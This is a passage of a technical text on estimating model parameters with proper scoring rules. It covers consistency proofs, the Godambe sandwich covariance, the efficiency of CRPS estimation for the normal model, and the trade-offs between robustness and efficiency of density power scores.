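- Some function of y with a finite mean is at least as large as f(y, θ) for every θ.
- The parameter is identifiable.

No assumption limits how low f can go.

Because the log score is strictly proper, any wrong θ has a negative expected advantage, equal to minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each observation, someaximum advantage is achievable within a small ball of parameter values around θ. As the ball shrinks, the expected value of this maximum falls towards the expected advantage of θ itself, so it is negative for a small enough ball. By compactness, finitely many such balls cover all the parameter values at distance ε or more from θ₀. The law of large numbers, applied to each ball, shows that the sample average of the maximum advantage is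 negative for every ball in a large enough sample. Every θ in these balls then has a lower average score than θ₀. The maximum likelihood estimate always scores at least as well as θ₀, so it must lie within ε of θ₀.

The coin example shows why the balls must be small. Among forecasts from 0.5 to 0.6, the best Brier score on heads is −0.16, from 0.6, and the best on tails is −0.25, from 0.5. Picking the better of these two forecasts after each toss would average −0.187, which beats the true forecast's −0.21, so this interval is too wide for the argument to work. For forecasts from 0.58 to 0.6, the same calculation gives −0.213, which is worse than −0.21, so in the long run every forecast in that interval has a lower average score than the true forecast.

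The proof doesn't otherwise depend on the log score. With f(y, θ) = S(P_θ, y) − S(P_θ₀, y), the expected advantage is −d(P_θ, P_θ₀), which is negative for any strictly proper score, and the remaining steps are unchanged. Pfanzagl (1969) worked at this level of generality in *On the measurability and consistency of minimum contrast estimates*. Michel and Pfanzagl call the functions f_θ a family of contrast functions if, when the data come from P_θ, the mean of f_θ is smaller than the mean of f_τ for every other τ. When f_θ(y) = −S(P_θ, y), this condition means that S is strictly proper among the members of the model.

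*Variational Analysis of Constrained M-Estimators* (2017) develops the one-sided idea further, tracing it to Wald and Huber. It uses a one-sided law of large numbers instead of uniform laws, so it needs no upper bound on the loss, which means no lower bound on the score when scores are rewards.

### Regression

In regression, the forecast depends on a *covariate* x, such as yesterday's pressure, and the model supplies a distribution P_θ,x for the outcome at each x. The estimator maximises the average of S(P_θ,x_i, y_i). Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem that a score is strictly proper if and only if, in every regression problem, only the true conditional distributions achieve the best expected score, ignoring differences on a set of x values with probability zero.

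The expected score lost by a set of forecasts is the divergence at each x, averaged over x. No divergence is negative, so the average is zero only if the forecast is right at almost every x. The converse follows from the case where the covariate never varies. Regression then reduces to forecasting a single distribution, and the condition becomes the definition of strict propriety.

With covariates, identifiability depends on their values as well as on the model. If mean rainfall is a + bx and x equals 2 on every day in the data, then a = 1, b = 2 and a = 3, b = 1 both give a mean of 5, and no score can distinguish them. Any two different parameter values must give different forecasts over a range of x that keeps occurring in the data.

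Often the covariates are not random at all. A scientist may set the doses in an experiment, or x may be calendar time. The observations are then independent but have different distributions, and a larger sample may use a whole new set of covariate values instead of adding to the old one. Bücher and colleagues prove strong consistency of the optimum score estimator in this setting. Their assumptions resemble Wald's, with additions to handle the covariates:

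- **Covariates.** As n grows, the spread of covariate values settles down to a limiting distribution. Evenly spaced points i/n, for example, approach a uniform distribution.
- **Model.** The parameter set is compact, the forecast distribution changes continuously with both x and the parameter, and any wrong parameter gives a wrong forecast on a set of x with positive probability in the limiting distribution.
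- **Score.** The score is strictly proper, never plus infinity, and upper semicontinuous in the parameter and the outcome together. At the true parameter, it is continuous in x and y except on a set of probability zero.
- **Tails.** A single random variable with a finite second moment has tails at least as heavy as those of every score the true model can produce. A similar bound applies to the best positive score in a small ball around each wrong parameter.

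The assumption about tails keeps the scores from becoming more extreme as the design changes. It is stronger than the finite mean that suffices for identically distributed data, because Bücher and colleagues allow any dependence between the sample of size n and the sample of size n + 1. Uniform integrability, a weaker condition, is enough for ordinary consistency. For the CRPS, strong consistency needs moments of order slightly above two to be bounded over the whole model, while ordinary consistency needs moments of order slightly above one. The estimator also need not maximise the average score exactly. Its average score only has to match that of the true parameter up to a vanishing error, which helps when an optimiser stops early.

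Scores of minus infinity motivated the paper. Hydrologists and climate scientists fit the *generalized extreme value distribution* to data such as the heaviest rainfall of each year. It has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ, and when ξ is negative it has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. With μ = 100 mm, σ = 20 mm and ξ = −0.2, the limit is 200 mm. One year with 210 mm gives these parameters a log score of minus infinity, and their average score stays at minus infinity however much data is added. Many consistency theorems assume finite scores and so do not cover this case, and Bücher and colleagues knew of no earlier formal proof for extreme-value regression by maximum likelihood. A Wald-style argument can easily handle such scores, since a very low score for a wrong parameter value only makes it easier to rule out in favor of the true one. Bücher and colleagues have to keep ξ above −1, because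 below that value the density goes to infinity at the upper limit.

A model can also be correct only in the limit. For example, the maximum of a large block of heavy-tailed observations approximately follows a *Fréchet distribution*, and the approximation improves as the blocks grow. Maximum likelihood still recovers the shape and the regression coefficients if the block size grows faster than the logarithm of the number of blocks. With slower growth, a few blocks could have maxima near zero, where the Fréchet log density is extremely low.

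### Time series

Observations in a time series depend on one another, so the law of large numbers for independent data does not apply. The usual solution is to score one-step-ahead forecasts. On day t, the model forecasts y_t from the outcomes up to day t − 1, and the estimator maximises the sum of the daily scores. For the log score, this sum is the full log-likelihood, because the joint density of a series is the product of its one-step-ahead densities. Dawid and colleagues show more generally that the sum of proper scores for conditional distributions is a proper score for the joint distribution.

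Let s_t(θ) be the gradient of the day-t score with respect to θ. Given the past, y_t really does follow the forecast distribution at θ₀, so the zero-mean property of the estimating function holds day by day:

E[s_t(θ₀) | y_1, …, y_{t−1}] = 0.

Terms with this property, a mean of zero given the past, are called *martingale differences*. Terms from different days are uncorrelated, even if the observations are not. The value of s_u from an earlier day u is already known when day t begins, so the mean of s_u s_t given the past is s_u times zero, and the overall mean is also zero. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances, as with independent data. If these variances stay bounded, the average of the terms shrinks to zero.

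Suppose each day repeats the previous day's weather, wet or dry, with probability r = 0.7, so that outcomes on successive days have a correlation of 0.4. The one-day-ahead forecast of rain is r after a wet day and 1 − r after a dry one. The Brier score then gives s_t = 2(z_t − r), where z_t is 1 if day t repeats the weather of day t − 1 and 0 if not. The z_t are independent, so the terms s_t are too, even though the weather is correlated. The estimate of r is the share of days that repeat the previous day's weather. With two-day-ahead forecasts, the terms still have mean zero, but successive forecasts share a day of unknown weather, so their errors can be correlated.

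The same decomposition applies when we compare the true parameters with a rival θ. On each day, the true parameters' expected advantage in score, given the past, is the divergence between the two forecasts for that day. The actual advantage differs from this by a martingale difference. Over a long series the martingale differences average out, so the true parameters have the better average score if the average divergence stays above some positive number. This condition fails for a parameter that affects only the first day's forecast. Its contribution to the average divergence shrinks to zero, so even an endless series would not reveal it.

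This argument covers one rival at a time, and a full proof still needs a one-sided bound over all of them. *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate of an Unknown Parameter* (Wald, 1948) studied maximum likelihood with dependent observations. *Extension to Markov Processes of a Result by A. Wald* (Roussas, 1965) extended Wald's 1949 proof to Markov processes, in which the next observation depends on the past only through the present one.

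### Parameters that give the same distribution

Suppose an instrument records the size of an error but not its sign. If the error is normal with mean μ, the recorded value follows a *folded normal* distribution, which is the same for μ = 2 and μ = −2. The expected score therefore has two equal peaks, and we cannot tell which is the true mean however much data we collect. Mallik (2025), in *Orbit-Hausdorff Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators for the Folded Normal Model*, treats μ and −μ as one point and measures the distance from the estimate to the nearer of the two. Maximum likelihood is consistent in that sense. Requiring μ ≥ 0 also removes the ambiguity.

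A mixture of two normal distributions has a similar symmetry, since swapping the labels of the components changes the parameters but not the distribution. (Likewise, permuting the hidden units of a neural network changes its weights but not its output.) Putting the components in a fixed order usually removes the ambiguity, but not if the data come from a single normal distribution and the model has two components. The two components can then coincide, with any weights, or one can have weight zero and any mean and standard deviation. The best parameters therefore form a continuous set, and we can hope only that the estimate approaches that set. *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions* (Redner, 1981) extended Wald's result to such cases, including clustering with an unknown number of clusters. The fitted distribution can still be accurate,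 so the ambiguity matters mainly to someone who wants to interpret the parameters.

### A score that sees only the mean

The negative squared error of the forecast's mean is a proper score, but it cannot estimate the standard deviation σ of a normal model. The average score does not depend on σ, so σ = 0.1 scores as well as σ = 100.

The same score works for the exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, because any two different exponential distributions have different means, and the score separates them. The score therefore satisfies Michel and Pfanzagl's contrast condition for the exponential model but not for the normal one.

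### A likelihood with no maximum

The log score is strictly proper, and a two-component normal mixture is identifiable when the components are distinct and in a fixed order. Maximum likelihood still fails, because the likelihood has no upper limit. Mallik proves this by centring one component on a single observation and letting its standard deviation shrink to zero. The density at that observation goes to infinity, while the other component keeps the density at the remaining observations above zero.

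The effect can be calculated in a simple version of the model, with half the weight on a fixed standard normal distribution and half on a normal distribution with unknown μ and σ. Suppose the true values are μ = 0 and σ = 1, so that the data are standard normal, and one of 100 observations is exactly 0. Narrowing the unknown component to a spike at that observation halves the density at each of the other 99. To compensate, the spike must raise the density at 0 by a factor of 2⁹⁹, which it does once σ falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The spike then scores higher than the true parameters, and its score keeps rising as σ shrinks.

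At any fixed μ and σ, the average log score still converges to its expectation. The problem is spikes that follow the data, as in the moving-spike example. Wald's proof does not apply because its one-sided bound fails. In any set of parameters that lets σ approach zero around an observation, that observation's best log score is infinite.

The estimate can still be right when the bound fails. A single normal distribution also has an unbounded log density when it is centred on an observation and its σ shrinks to zero, but the other observations then get very bad scores because no second component covers them. As Coretto notes, a sample with at least two different values has a maximum likelihood estimate, the sample mean and the uncorrected sample standard deviation, and this estimate is consistent. Bücher and colleagues mention grouping observations as a possible remedy when the parameter set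 is not compact. For the normal model, scoring the data in pairs works because no narrow normal distribution can fit two different values.

For mixtures, the statistician has to rule out the spikes. Mallik restores consistency, up to the labeling of the components, by restricting the parameters to a compact set in which the weights stay above a minimum, the means stay bounded, and the standard deviations stay away from zero and infinity. A penalty on extreme means and standard deviations also works, even if it weakens as the sample grows, as long as it does not weaken too fast.

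The CRPS avoids this problem because it is minus the integral of a square. It can never exceed zero, which limits how much a model can gain by fitting one observation perfectly. In the simple mixture, collapsing the unknown component onto 0 puts a step of height one half into the forecast's cumulative distribution. For standard normal data, this lowers the expected score by 0.058 per observation, so in a large sample the collapsed model scores below the true one. The CRPS is also defined for a component with zero width, so the parameter set can include σ = 0. The theorem of Bücher and colleagues still requires upper bounds on |μ| and σ to keep that set compact, but it does not require the lower bound on σ that maximum likelihood needs.

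## How large the estimation error is: the Godambe information matrix

With enough data, a consistent estimate gets arbitrarily close to θ₀, but consistency alone does not determine how far off an estimate from 100 observations is likely to be. For smooth scores, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Its size also depends on how much the score's gradient varies between observations and how fast the mean gradient changes as θ moves away from θ₀.

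### Unbiased estimating equations

When the optimum score estimate θ̂ lies in the interior of the parameter set, the score gradients s(y_i, θ̂) sum to zero. This estimating equation is *unbiased*, meaning that its terms have mean zero when θ is the true value, because the expected score is highest there. The argument assumes that we can interchange differentiation and expectation. It doesn't require the model to be correct, since Dawid and colleagues show that the gradient for a wrong model has mean zero at the pseudo-true parameter.

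A criterion that looks sensible but is not a proper score can fail this test. Suppose that waiting times have mean θ and standard deviation θ, as in the exponential distribution. Weighted least squares divides each squared error by its variance and minimises the sum of (y_i − θ)²/θ². The minimum is at Σy_i²/Σy_i, which converges to twice the true mean. If the true mean wait is 10 minutes, the estimate converges to 20. The estimate is too large because increasing θ also increases the denominator, which reduces the sum.

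In their 1989 overview *Estimating Functions*, Godambe and Kale correct this failure of least squares by dropping the part of the gradient that comes from differentiating the variance. Here that leaves Σ(y_i − θ)/θ² = 0, whose solution is the sample mean. The full log score of a normal distribution with mean and standard deviation both equal to θ also removes the bias, because its extra term, −log θ, penalises large values of θ.

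An unbiased estimating equation can give a biased estimate. For example, the maximum likelihood estimate of an exponential distribution's rate is one over the sample mean, which is on average 11% too high with ten observations. Godambe and Kale consider such bias a minor drawback, since an unbiased estimate often does not exist. The bias in this example shrinks like 1/n, so in large samples it is small compared with the random error.

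### From the equation to the error

Take a single parameter first. In a large sample θ̂ is close to θ₀, so a straight line approximates s between them:

0 = Σ s(y_i, θ̂) ≈ Σ s(y_i, θ₀) + (θ̂ − θ₀) Σ s′(y_i, θ₀),

where s′ is the derivative of s with respect to θ. Let K = −E[s′(Y, θ₀)]. By the law of large numbers, the last sum is close to −nK, and solving for the error gives

θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ (1/K) × (1/n) Σ s(y_i, θ₀).

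The error is therefore approximately an average of n independent terms with mean zero. Let J = E[s(Y, θ₀)²], the variance of one term before it is divided by K. By the central limit theorem, the error is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance J/(nK²).

With several parameters, s is a vector, J is the matrix E[s sᵀ] and K is minus the expected matrix of derivatives of s. The same steps give the variance matrix

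K⁻¹ J K⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call K⁻¹JK⁻¹ the *sandwich covariance* because J sits between two copies of K⁻¹. Its inverse, G = KJ⁻¹K, is the *Godambe information matrix* for one observation, so the variance can also be written as G⁻¹/n.

A proof has to justify the straight-line step. For a single parameter, the mean value theorem makes the expansion exact if s′ is evaluated at some point between θ₀ and θ̂ instead of at θ₀. This point converges to θ₀ because θ̂ is consistent, so consistency has to be proved first. If the average of s′ also converges uniformly in a neighbourhood of θ₀, then its value at this point tends to −K as well.

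For the coin, the Brier score has s = 2(y − p), so J = 4p(1 − p) and K = 2. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n, which for p = 0.7 and 100 tosses gives a standard error of 0.046. The log score has J = K = 1/(p(1 − p)) and the same variance, because both scores give the share of heads as the estimate of p.

The expansion also shows that each observation y moves the estimate by about K⁻¹s(y, θ₀)/n. K⁻¹s is called the *influence function*, and Dawid and Musio note that its mean square is G⁻¹, so an estimate is imprecise if typical observations move it a lot.

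### Noise and curvature

*Comparisons of Hyvärinen and pairwise estimators in two simple linear time series* (2014) calls J the variability matrix and K the sensitivity matrix. J measures the noise in the gradient. At the true parameter the average gradient has mean zero, but in a particular sample it differs from zero by an amount of order √(J/n). K measures how quickly the gradient changes with θ, and therefore how far the estimate must move to bring the average gradient back to zero. K is also the curvature of the divergence at the true parameter.

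Suppose that 100 tosses of the 0.7 coin give 64 heads. At p = 0.7, the average gradient of the Brier score is 2(0.64 − 0.7) = −0.12. The gradient changes by 2 for each unit of p, so the estimate has to move down by 0.06. The log score has a larger average gradient at the same point, −0.286, but its expected gradient is also steeper, with K = 4.76. Dividing 0.286 by 4.76 gives the same downward move of 0.06.

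Neither matrix alone shows how large the estimation error is, because doubling a score multiplies J by four and K by two but leaves the estimates and their variance unchanged. Godambe and Kale therefore divide an estimating function by its expected derivative before comparing it with others. They want the function to be close to zero at the true parameter and far from zero elsewhere, and the standardised variance, J/K², measures both properties together.

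An observation in these formulas can be a whole trajectory rather than a single number. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) fits models of how drivers follow the car ahead, using the energy score, which extends the CRPS to multidimensional outcomes. There, J describes how the gradient varies between trajectories, and n is the number of independent trajectories, so recording the same trajectory at more instants does not increase n.

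### Why J equals K for the log score

The unbiasedness condition holds at every θ, provided that the data come from P_θ, so it is possible to differentiate it. Both s and the density p_θ change with θ, which gives

0 = d/dθ ∫ s(y, θ) p_θ(y) dy = ∫ s′ p_θ dy + ∫ s p_θ′ dy.

The first integral on the right is −K. Let u be the gradient of log p_θ(y), the estimating function of maximum likelihood. Since p_θ′ = u p_θ, the second integral is the expected value of s × u. Hence, for any proper score in a well-specified model,

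K = E[s u], or K = E[s uᵀ] with several parameters.

For the log score, s equals u, so K and J both equal E[u uᵀ], which is the Fisher information I. The sandwich then simplifies to I⁻¹, and the variance of the maximum likelihood estimator is I⁻¹/n. For any other score, K is the covariance of s with u, while J is the variance of s, and the two generally differ.

Rescaling the score can't make J equal K in general. For the Brier score and the coin, J/K = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.18 at p = 0.1, so no single factor works for every p. Programs for maximum likelihood often use the curvature K alone as the information. With the Brier score, such a program would report a variance of 1/(nK). For 100 tosses of a coin with p = 0.7, this gives a standard error of 0.071 instead of the correct 0.046.

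The identity can also fail for the log score if the model is wrong. Suppose a normal model fixes the standard deviation at 1, but the data have standard deviation 2. Maximum likelihood still estimates the mean by the sample average. The gradient is y − μ, so K = 1 and J = 4. With 100 observations, curvature alone gives a standard error of 0.1, while the sandwich gives 0.2, which is correct for the average of such data. *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (Khatib, Harel and colleagues, 2026) gives this general form for maximum likelihood, with both expectations taken under the true distribution and both matrices evaluated at the pseudo-true parameter.

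The sandwich then describes scatter around the pseudo-true parameter, which may be far from the quantity of interest. *Proper-Score Observation-Driven Filters* (Livieri and Palmari, 2026) studies methods that update a volatility estimate after each new observation. In one of its examples, a filter built on the CRPS estimates its own target almost as precisely as possible, but that target is only about 63% of the true variance.

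### No proper score beats the likelihood in large samples

When the model is right, the formula K = E[s u] puts a ceiling on G. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (E[s u])² ≤ E[s²] E[u²]. With one parameter, the left side is K² and the right side is J × I, so

G = K²/J ≤ I.

The large-sample variance of an optimum score estimator is therefore never below that of maximum likelihood. The ratio G/I is the *efficiency*, and it equals K²/(J I), the squared correlation between s and u. Livieri and Palmari use the same squared correlation to measure how efficiently a filter tracks its target.

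With several parameters, consider the vector u − KJ⁻¹s, which is what remains of u after predicting it linearly from s. Multiplying out its variance matrix gives

I − KJ⁻¹K − KJ⁻¹K + KJ⁻¹K = I − G.

A variance matrix cannot have a negative quadratic form, so G cannot exceed I in any direction. Maximum likelihood therefore estimates every parameter, and every weighted sum of parameters, with a large-sample variance no larger than under any other proper score.

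Equality requires the remainder to be zero, which means that u is a linear transformation of s that may depend on θ but not on y. For the coin, both gradients are multiples of y − p, so the Brier score loses no efficiency. *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators* similarly shows that, in a large class of scores that avoid the model's normalising constant, a score is fully efficient exactly when its gradient functions span the same space as those of the log score.

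V. P. Godambe's result of 1960 concerns estimating equations in general, whether or not they come from a score. He considered all functions g of the data and a single parameter that have mean zero at every θ and satisfy mild smoothness conditions. He called g optimal if it minimises

E[g²] / (E[g′])²

at every θ, and proved that the gradient of the log-likelihood does so. Godambe and Thompson (1974), in *Estimating Equations in the Presence of a Nuisance Parameter*, summarise this as an optimality property of the likelihood equation among unbiased estimating equations. The optimal function is unique apart from a factor that does not depend on the data.

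Godambe's theorem holds at any sample size because it compares equations, not the estimates that solve them. The expansion connects the theorem to estimates by showing that, in large samples, the error of an estimate behaves like the standardised function g/E[g′]. Godambe and Kale also point out that this function is the correction that Fisher's version of the Newton–Raphson method makes at each step, so the optimal equation needs the smallest corrections on average.

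The ceiling depends on a correct model. Khatib and colleagues give a counterexample in which all observations share a mean but one has a different variance, which the model ignores. Suppose nine of ten observations have variance 1 and the tenth has variance 0.01. Maximum likelihood under the equal-variance model takes the plain average, which has variance 0.09. The precise observation alone is also an unbiased estimator, with variance 0.01. The sandwich formula is therefore not a lower bound on the variance of estimators that are only required to be unbiased for the pseudo-true parameter.

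### Fitting a normal distribution with the CRPS

The normal model is simple enough to calculate everything by hand. With z = (y − μ)/σ, the CRPS is

S = σ [1/√π − 2φ(z) − z(2Φ(z) − 1)].

To differentiate with respect to μ, start with the bracket as a function of z. Since φ′(z) = −zφ(z), the second term contributes 2zφ(z) and the third contributes −(2Φ(z) − 1) − 2zφ(z). The terms in zφ(z) cancel. Multiplying the rest by σ and by dz/dμ = −1/σ leaves

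s_μ = 2Φ(z) − 1.

Gneiting and Raftery give this function and describe it as a smooth version of the function used in Huber's robust estimator of a mean. An observation one standard deviation above the mean contributes 0.68 to the equation, and an observation three standard deviations above it contributes 0.997. With the log score, the gradient is z/σ, so the more distant observation contributes three times as much.

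If the model is right, Φ(z) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because it is the outcome's cumulative distribution function evaluated at the outcome. Then 2Φ(z) − 1 is uniform between −1 and 1, so its mean is zero and its variance, J, is 1/3.

For K, the derivative of s_μ with respect to μ is −2φ(z)/σ. The expected value of φ(z) is the integral of φ², which is 1/(2√π), so K = 1/(σ√π). The variance of the estimated mean is

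J/(nK²) = πσ²/(3n) ≈ 1.047σ²/n.

The maximum likelihood estimator has variance σ²/n, so the efficiency of the CRPS estimator is 3/π, or 95.5%. As a check on K, when σ = 1 and the mean is off by 1, the approximate divergence ½K is 0.28, close to the exact value of 0.27.

The derivative with respect to σ has two parts, since σ appears both in front of the bracket and inside z. The terms containing 2Φ(z) − 1 cancel, leaving

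s_σ = 1/√π − 2φ(z).

This is negative for observations near the mean, which pull the estimate of σ down, and positive for distant ones. Its mean is zero because the expected value of 2φ(z) is 1/√π. Its variance is four times that of φ(z). The integral of φ³ is 1/(2π√3), so

J = 4 [1/(2π√3) − 1/(4π)] = (2/√3 − 1)/π ≈ 0.049.

The derivative of s_σ with respect to σ is −2z²φ(z)/σ. The expected value of z²φ(z) is 1/(4√π), which makes K = 1/(2σ√π). The variance of the estimated standard deviation is therefore

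J/(nK²) = (8/√3 − 4)σ²/n ≈ 0.619σ²/n.

Maximum likelihood has 0.5σ²/n, so the efficiency is 81%.

| Parameter | s for the CRPS | J | K | n × variance, CRPS | n × variance, maximum likelihood | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | 2Φ(z) − 1 | 1/3 | 1/(σ√π) | 1.047σ² | σ² | 95.5% |
| Standard deviation σ | 1/√π − 2φ(z) | 0.049 | 1/(2σ√π) | 0.619σ² | 0.5σ² | 81% |

These figures hold whether the statistician estimates one parameter or both. Since s_μ is an odd function of z and s_σ is an even one, their product averages to zero, and so the off-diagonal entry of J is zero. The off-diagonal entry of K is zero by the same symmetry.

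Estimation with the CRPS requires about 5% more observations than maximum likelihood to estimate the mean equally well, and about 24% more for the standard deviation. With 100 observations and a true σ of 20 mm, the CRPS gives standard errors of 2.05 mm for the mean and 1.57 mm for the standard deviation, compared with 2.00 mm and 1.41 mm for maximum likelihood.

The CRPS loses more efficiency for σ than for the mean because it responds less than the log score to distant observations, which carry much of the information about spread. The log score's gradient for σ is (z² − 1)/σ. At σ = 1, this is 3 for an observation two standard deviations from the mean and 8 for one at three. The CRPS gradient rises only from 0.46 to 0.56 between the same two points and never exceeds 0.564. As a result, its correlation with u is 0.90 for σ, compared with 0.98 for the mean.

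### Estimating J and K from data

The formulas for J and K involve the true distribution, which the statistician does not know. Dawid and colleagues replace the expectations with sums over the data and θ₀ with the estimate. Written as averages, the estimates are

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ s(y_i, θ̂) s(y_i, θ̂)ᵀ and K̂ = −(1/n) Σ ∂s(y_i, θ̂)/∂θᵀ,

and the estimated variance of θ̂ is K̂⁻¹ĴK̂⁻¹/n.

Suppose five days have 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 mm of rain, and we fit a normal model with σ fixed at 2 mm. By symmetry, the CRPS estimate of the mean is 10 mm. The values of z are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the values of s_μ are −0.683, −0.383, 0, 0.383 and 0.683. The average of s_μ² is Ĵ = 0.245, and the average of 2φ(z)/σ is K̂ = 0.317. The estimated variance of the CRPS estimate is 0.245/(5 × 0.317²) = 0.49, so its standard error is 0.70 mm.

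One can also compute J and K by putting the estimate into the model's formulas. The variance πσ²/(3n) then gives a standard error of 0.92 mm. This differs from the answer based on averages over the data because the five observations are less spread out than a normal distribution with σ = 2 mm would suggest. The model's formulas usually give a less noisy answer if the model is right. The averages over the data remain valid in large samples even when the model is wrong, but five observations are far too few to rely on them.

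Some models have no convenient formula for J or K. If the fitted model is easy to simulate from, averages over simulated outcomes can replace the expectations, again assuming the model is right. For other models, the matrices can be derived algebraically even though the likelihood is not feasible to compute. Yuen and Stoev (2013), in *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models*, derive computable covariance matrices for models of joint extremes, such as heavy rainfall at several sites.

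Dependence between observations affects J more than K. For one-step-ahead forecasts from a correct time-series model, the gradients are uncorrelated, so Ĵ needs no change. For forecasts further ahead, J must include the covariances between neighbouring gradients. If these covariances are positive, leaving them out makes the standard errors too small.

### When the normal approximation fails

The derivation relies on these *regularity conditions*, which overlap with the lists that Khatib and colleagues and *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* give:

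- One parameter value has the best expected score, and the estimator converges to it.
- That value lies inside the parameter set, not on its boundary.
- The score is twice differentiable in θ near that value, and the average second derivative converges uniformly there.
- Differentiation and integration can change places.
- J is finite and K is invertible.

K is not invertible if the divergence is too flat at the true parameter value. In the folded normal model with known standard deviation, the log score's gradient at μ = 0 is zero for every observation, so J and K are both zero. The error in the estimated size of μ then shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four times.

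A true parameter value on the boundary of the allowed range causes a different problem. Suppose the mean of a normal distribution cannot be negative, its true value is 0 and σ = 1 is known. Without the restriction, the CRPS estimate from 100 observations would be roughly normal around 0 with a standard error of 0.102. Half of all samples would give a negative value, and in those samples the restricted estimate is exactly 0, where the gradient is negative instead of zero, so the estimate does not solve the estimating equation. Over all samples, the restricted estimate has a mean of 0.041 and a standard deviation of 0.060. More data shrink both numbers, but half of the estimates remain at 0, so the distribution never becomes normal.

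If the range of possible outcomes depends on θ, differentiation and integration may not be interchangeable, and even the information bound can fail. Suppose waiting times are uniform between 0 and θ. The density is 1/θ for every possible observation, so u = −1/θ, which does not have mean zero. The maximum likelihood estimate is the longest observed wait, which is below θ by about θ/n on average. The CRPS still gives an unbiased estimating equation, with s = (y/θ)² − 1/3 when y is at most θ. Direct calculation gives J = 4/45, K = 2/(3θ) and a variance of θ²/(5n).

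The Fisher information bound does not apply in this model, because its proof needs K = E[s u], and here E[s u] is zero. The formula would give E[u²] = 1/θ² and a lower bound of θ²/n, which is five times the variance that the CRPS achieves. Maximum likelihood is still much more precise than the CRPS in this model. If θ is 10 minutes and there are 100 observations, maximum likelihood has a typical error of about 0.1 minutes, compared with a standard error of 0.45 minutes for the CRPS.

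## Exact calculations: efficiency and resistance to outliers

When the model is right, no proper score gives more precise parameter estimates in large samples than the log score. But real data contain mistakes, such as a rain gauge reading of 300 mm on a day with 30 mm of rain. One such reading can ruin a maximum likelihood estimate, which is the estimate the log score gives. Some other scores limit the effect of these errors and lose only a little precision on clean data. For simple models, we can calculate both the loss of precision and the resistance to outliers exactly.

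### The density power score

Basu, Harris and colleagues (1998), in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, introduced a family of scores with one adjustable number, α > 0. As a reward, the *density power score* is

S(P, y) = (1 + 1/α) p(y)^α − ∫ p(t)^(1+α) dt.

At α = 1 the score is 2p(y) − ∫ p², the continuous version of the Brier score. As α approaches zero, the score minus the constant 1/α approaches the log score, log p(y). Increasing α from near zero to 1 therefore moves from the log score, up to that constant, to the Brier score. Dawid and colleagues write γ for α + 1 and call a multiple of this score the Tsallis score.

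Let u be the gradient of log p_θ(y), as before. The estimating function is

s = (1 + α) [p^α u − ∫ p^(1+α) u dt].

Each observation's contribution to the likelihood equation is multiplied by p^α, and subtracting the integral keeps the equation unbiased. With a normal model and α = 0.5, an observation four standard deviations from the mean has about 2% of the weight of one at the mean.

For the mean of a normal distribution with known σ, the integral of p^(1+α) does not depend on μ. Apart from a constant factor,

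s = z e^(−αz²/2), with z = (y − μ)/σ.

To find J, note that e^(−αz²) times the standard normal density is proportional to a normal density with variance 1/(1 + 2α). This gives J = E[z² e^(−αz²)] = (1 + 2α)^(−3/2). The derivative of s with respect to μ is −(1 − αz²)e^(−αz²/2)/σ, and the same trick gives K = (1 + α)^(−3/2)/σ. The variance of the estimate is therefore

J/(nK²) = (σ²/n) (1 + α)³/(1 + 2α)^(3/2),

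and the efficiency is (1 + 2α)^(3/2)/(1 + α)³. A similar calculation gives the efficiency for σ.

| Score | Efficiency for μ | Efficiency for σ | Largest influence on μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 100% | 100% | unlimited |
| Density power, α = 0.1 | 99% | 98% | 2.21σ |
| Density power, α = 0.25 | 94% | 89% | 1.70σ |
| Density power, α = 0.5 | 84% | 73% | 1.58σ |
| Density power, α = 1 | 65% | 54% | 1.72σ |
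| CRPS | 95% | 81% | 1.77σ |

Dividing the last column by n gives roughly the most that a single observation can move the estimated mean. Most of the protection against outliers requires little loss of efficiency. Raising α from 0 to 0.25 reduces the efficiency for the mean by 6% and limits the influence of any observation. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces efficiency much more and slightly raises the limit, although distant observations then lose their influence sooner.

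The best α depends on how contaminated the data are, which the statistician rarely knows. In *On the ‘optimal’ density power divergence tuning parameter*, Basak, Basu and Jones (2021) say that finding the best compromise between efficiency and resistance to outliers is a major challenge. They refine an existing method of choosing α from the data so that it no longer depends on an initial estimate of the parameters.

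### The influence of one observation

One observation y among n moves the estimate by about 1/n times the influence function, K⁻¹s(y, θ₀). If s is bounded in y, this shift is bounded too, however extreme y is. Dawid and colleagues call such an estimator *B-robust*.

For the normal mean, the influence function of the log score is y − μ, which is unbounded. With z = (y − μ)/σ, the influence function of the CRPS is σ√π(2Φ(z) − 1), which levels off at 1.77σ. For the density power score it is σ(1 + α)^(3/2) z e^(−αz²/2), which peaks at z = 1/√α and then falls towards zero. A very distant observation therefore has almost no effect on the density power estimate, while its effect on the CRPS estimate stays near the maximum.

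Dawid and colleagues give general conditions for the separable Bregman family, which includes the log and density power scores. The estimator is B-robust exactly when ψ″(p_θ(y)) times the gradient of p_θ(y) is bounded in y for every θ. It is enough that two simpler conditions hold:

- ψ″ is bounded on every interval from 0 up to a finite number.
- The density and its gradient with respect to θ are bounded in y.

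The first condition depends only on the score, and the second only on the model. The Brier score satisfies the first because its ψ″ is always 2. The log score does not, because its ψ″(t) = 1/t grows without limit as the density t approaches zero. For the density power score, ψ″ is proportional to t^(α−1), so the first condition fails when α is below 1. The estimator can still be B-robust even then. In a location model with density f(y − θ), it is B-robust exactly when f^(α−1) f′ is bounded, which holds for the normal distribution at every α > 0.

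Setting α = 0 in that requirement gives f′/f, the gradient of the log density. This gradient is unbounded for the normal distribution but bounded for the Cauchy distribution, whose very heavy tails make extreme values more probable. Maximum likelihood is therefore already B-robust for the centre of a Cauchy distribution.

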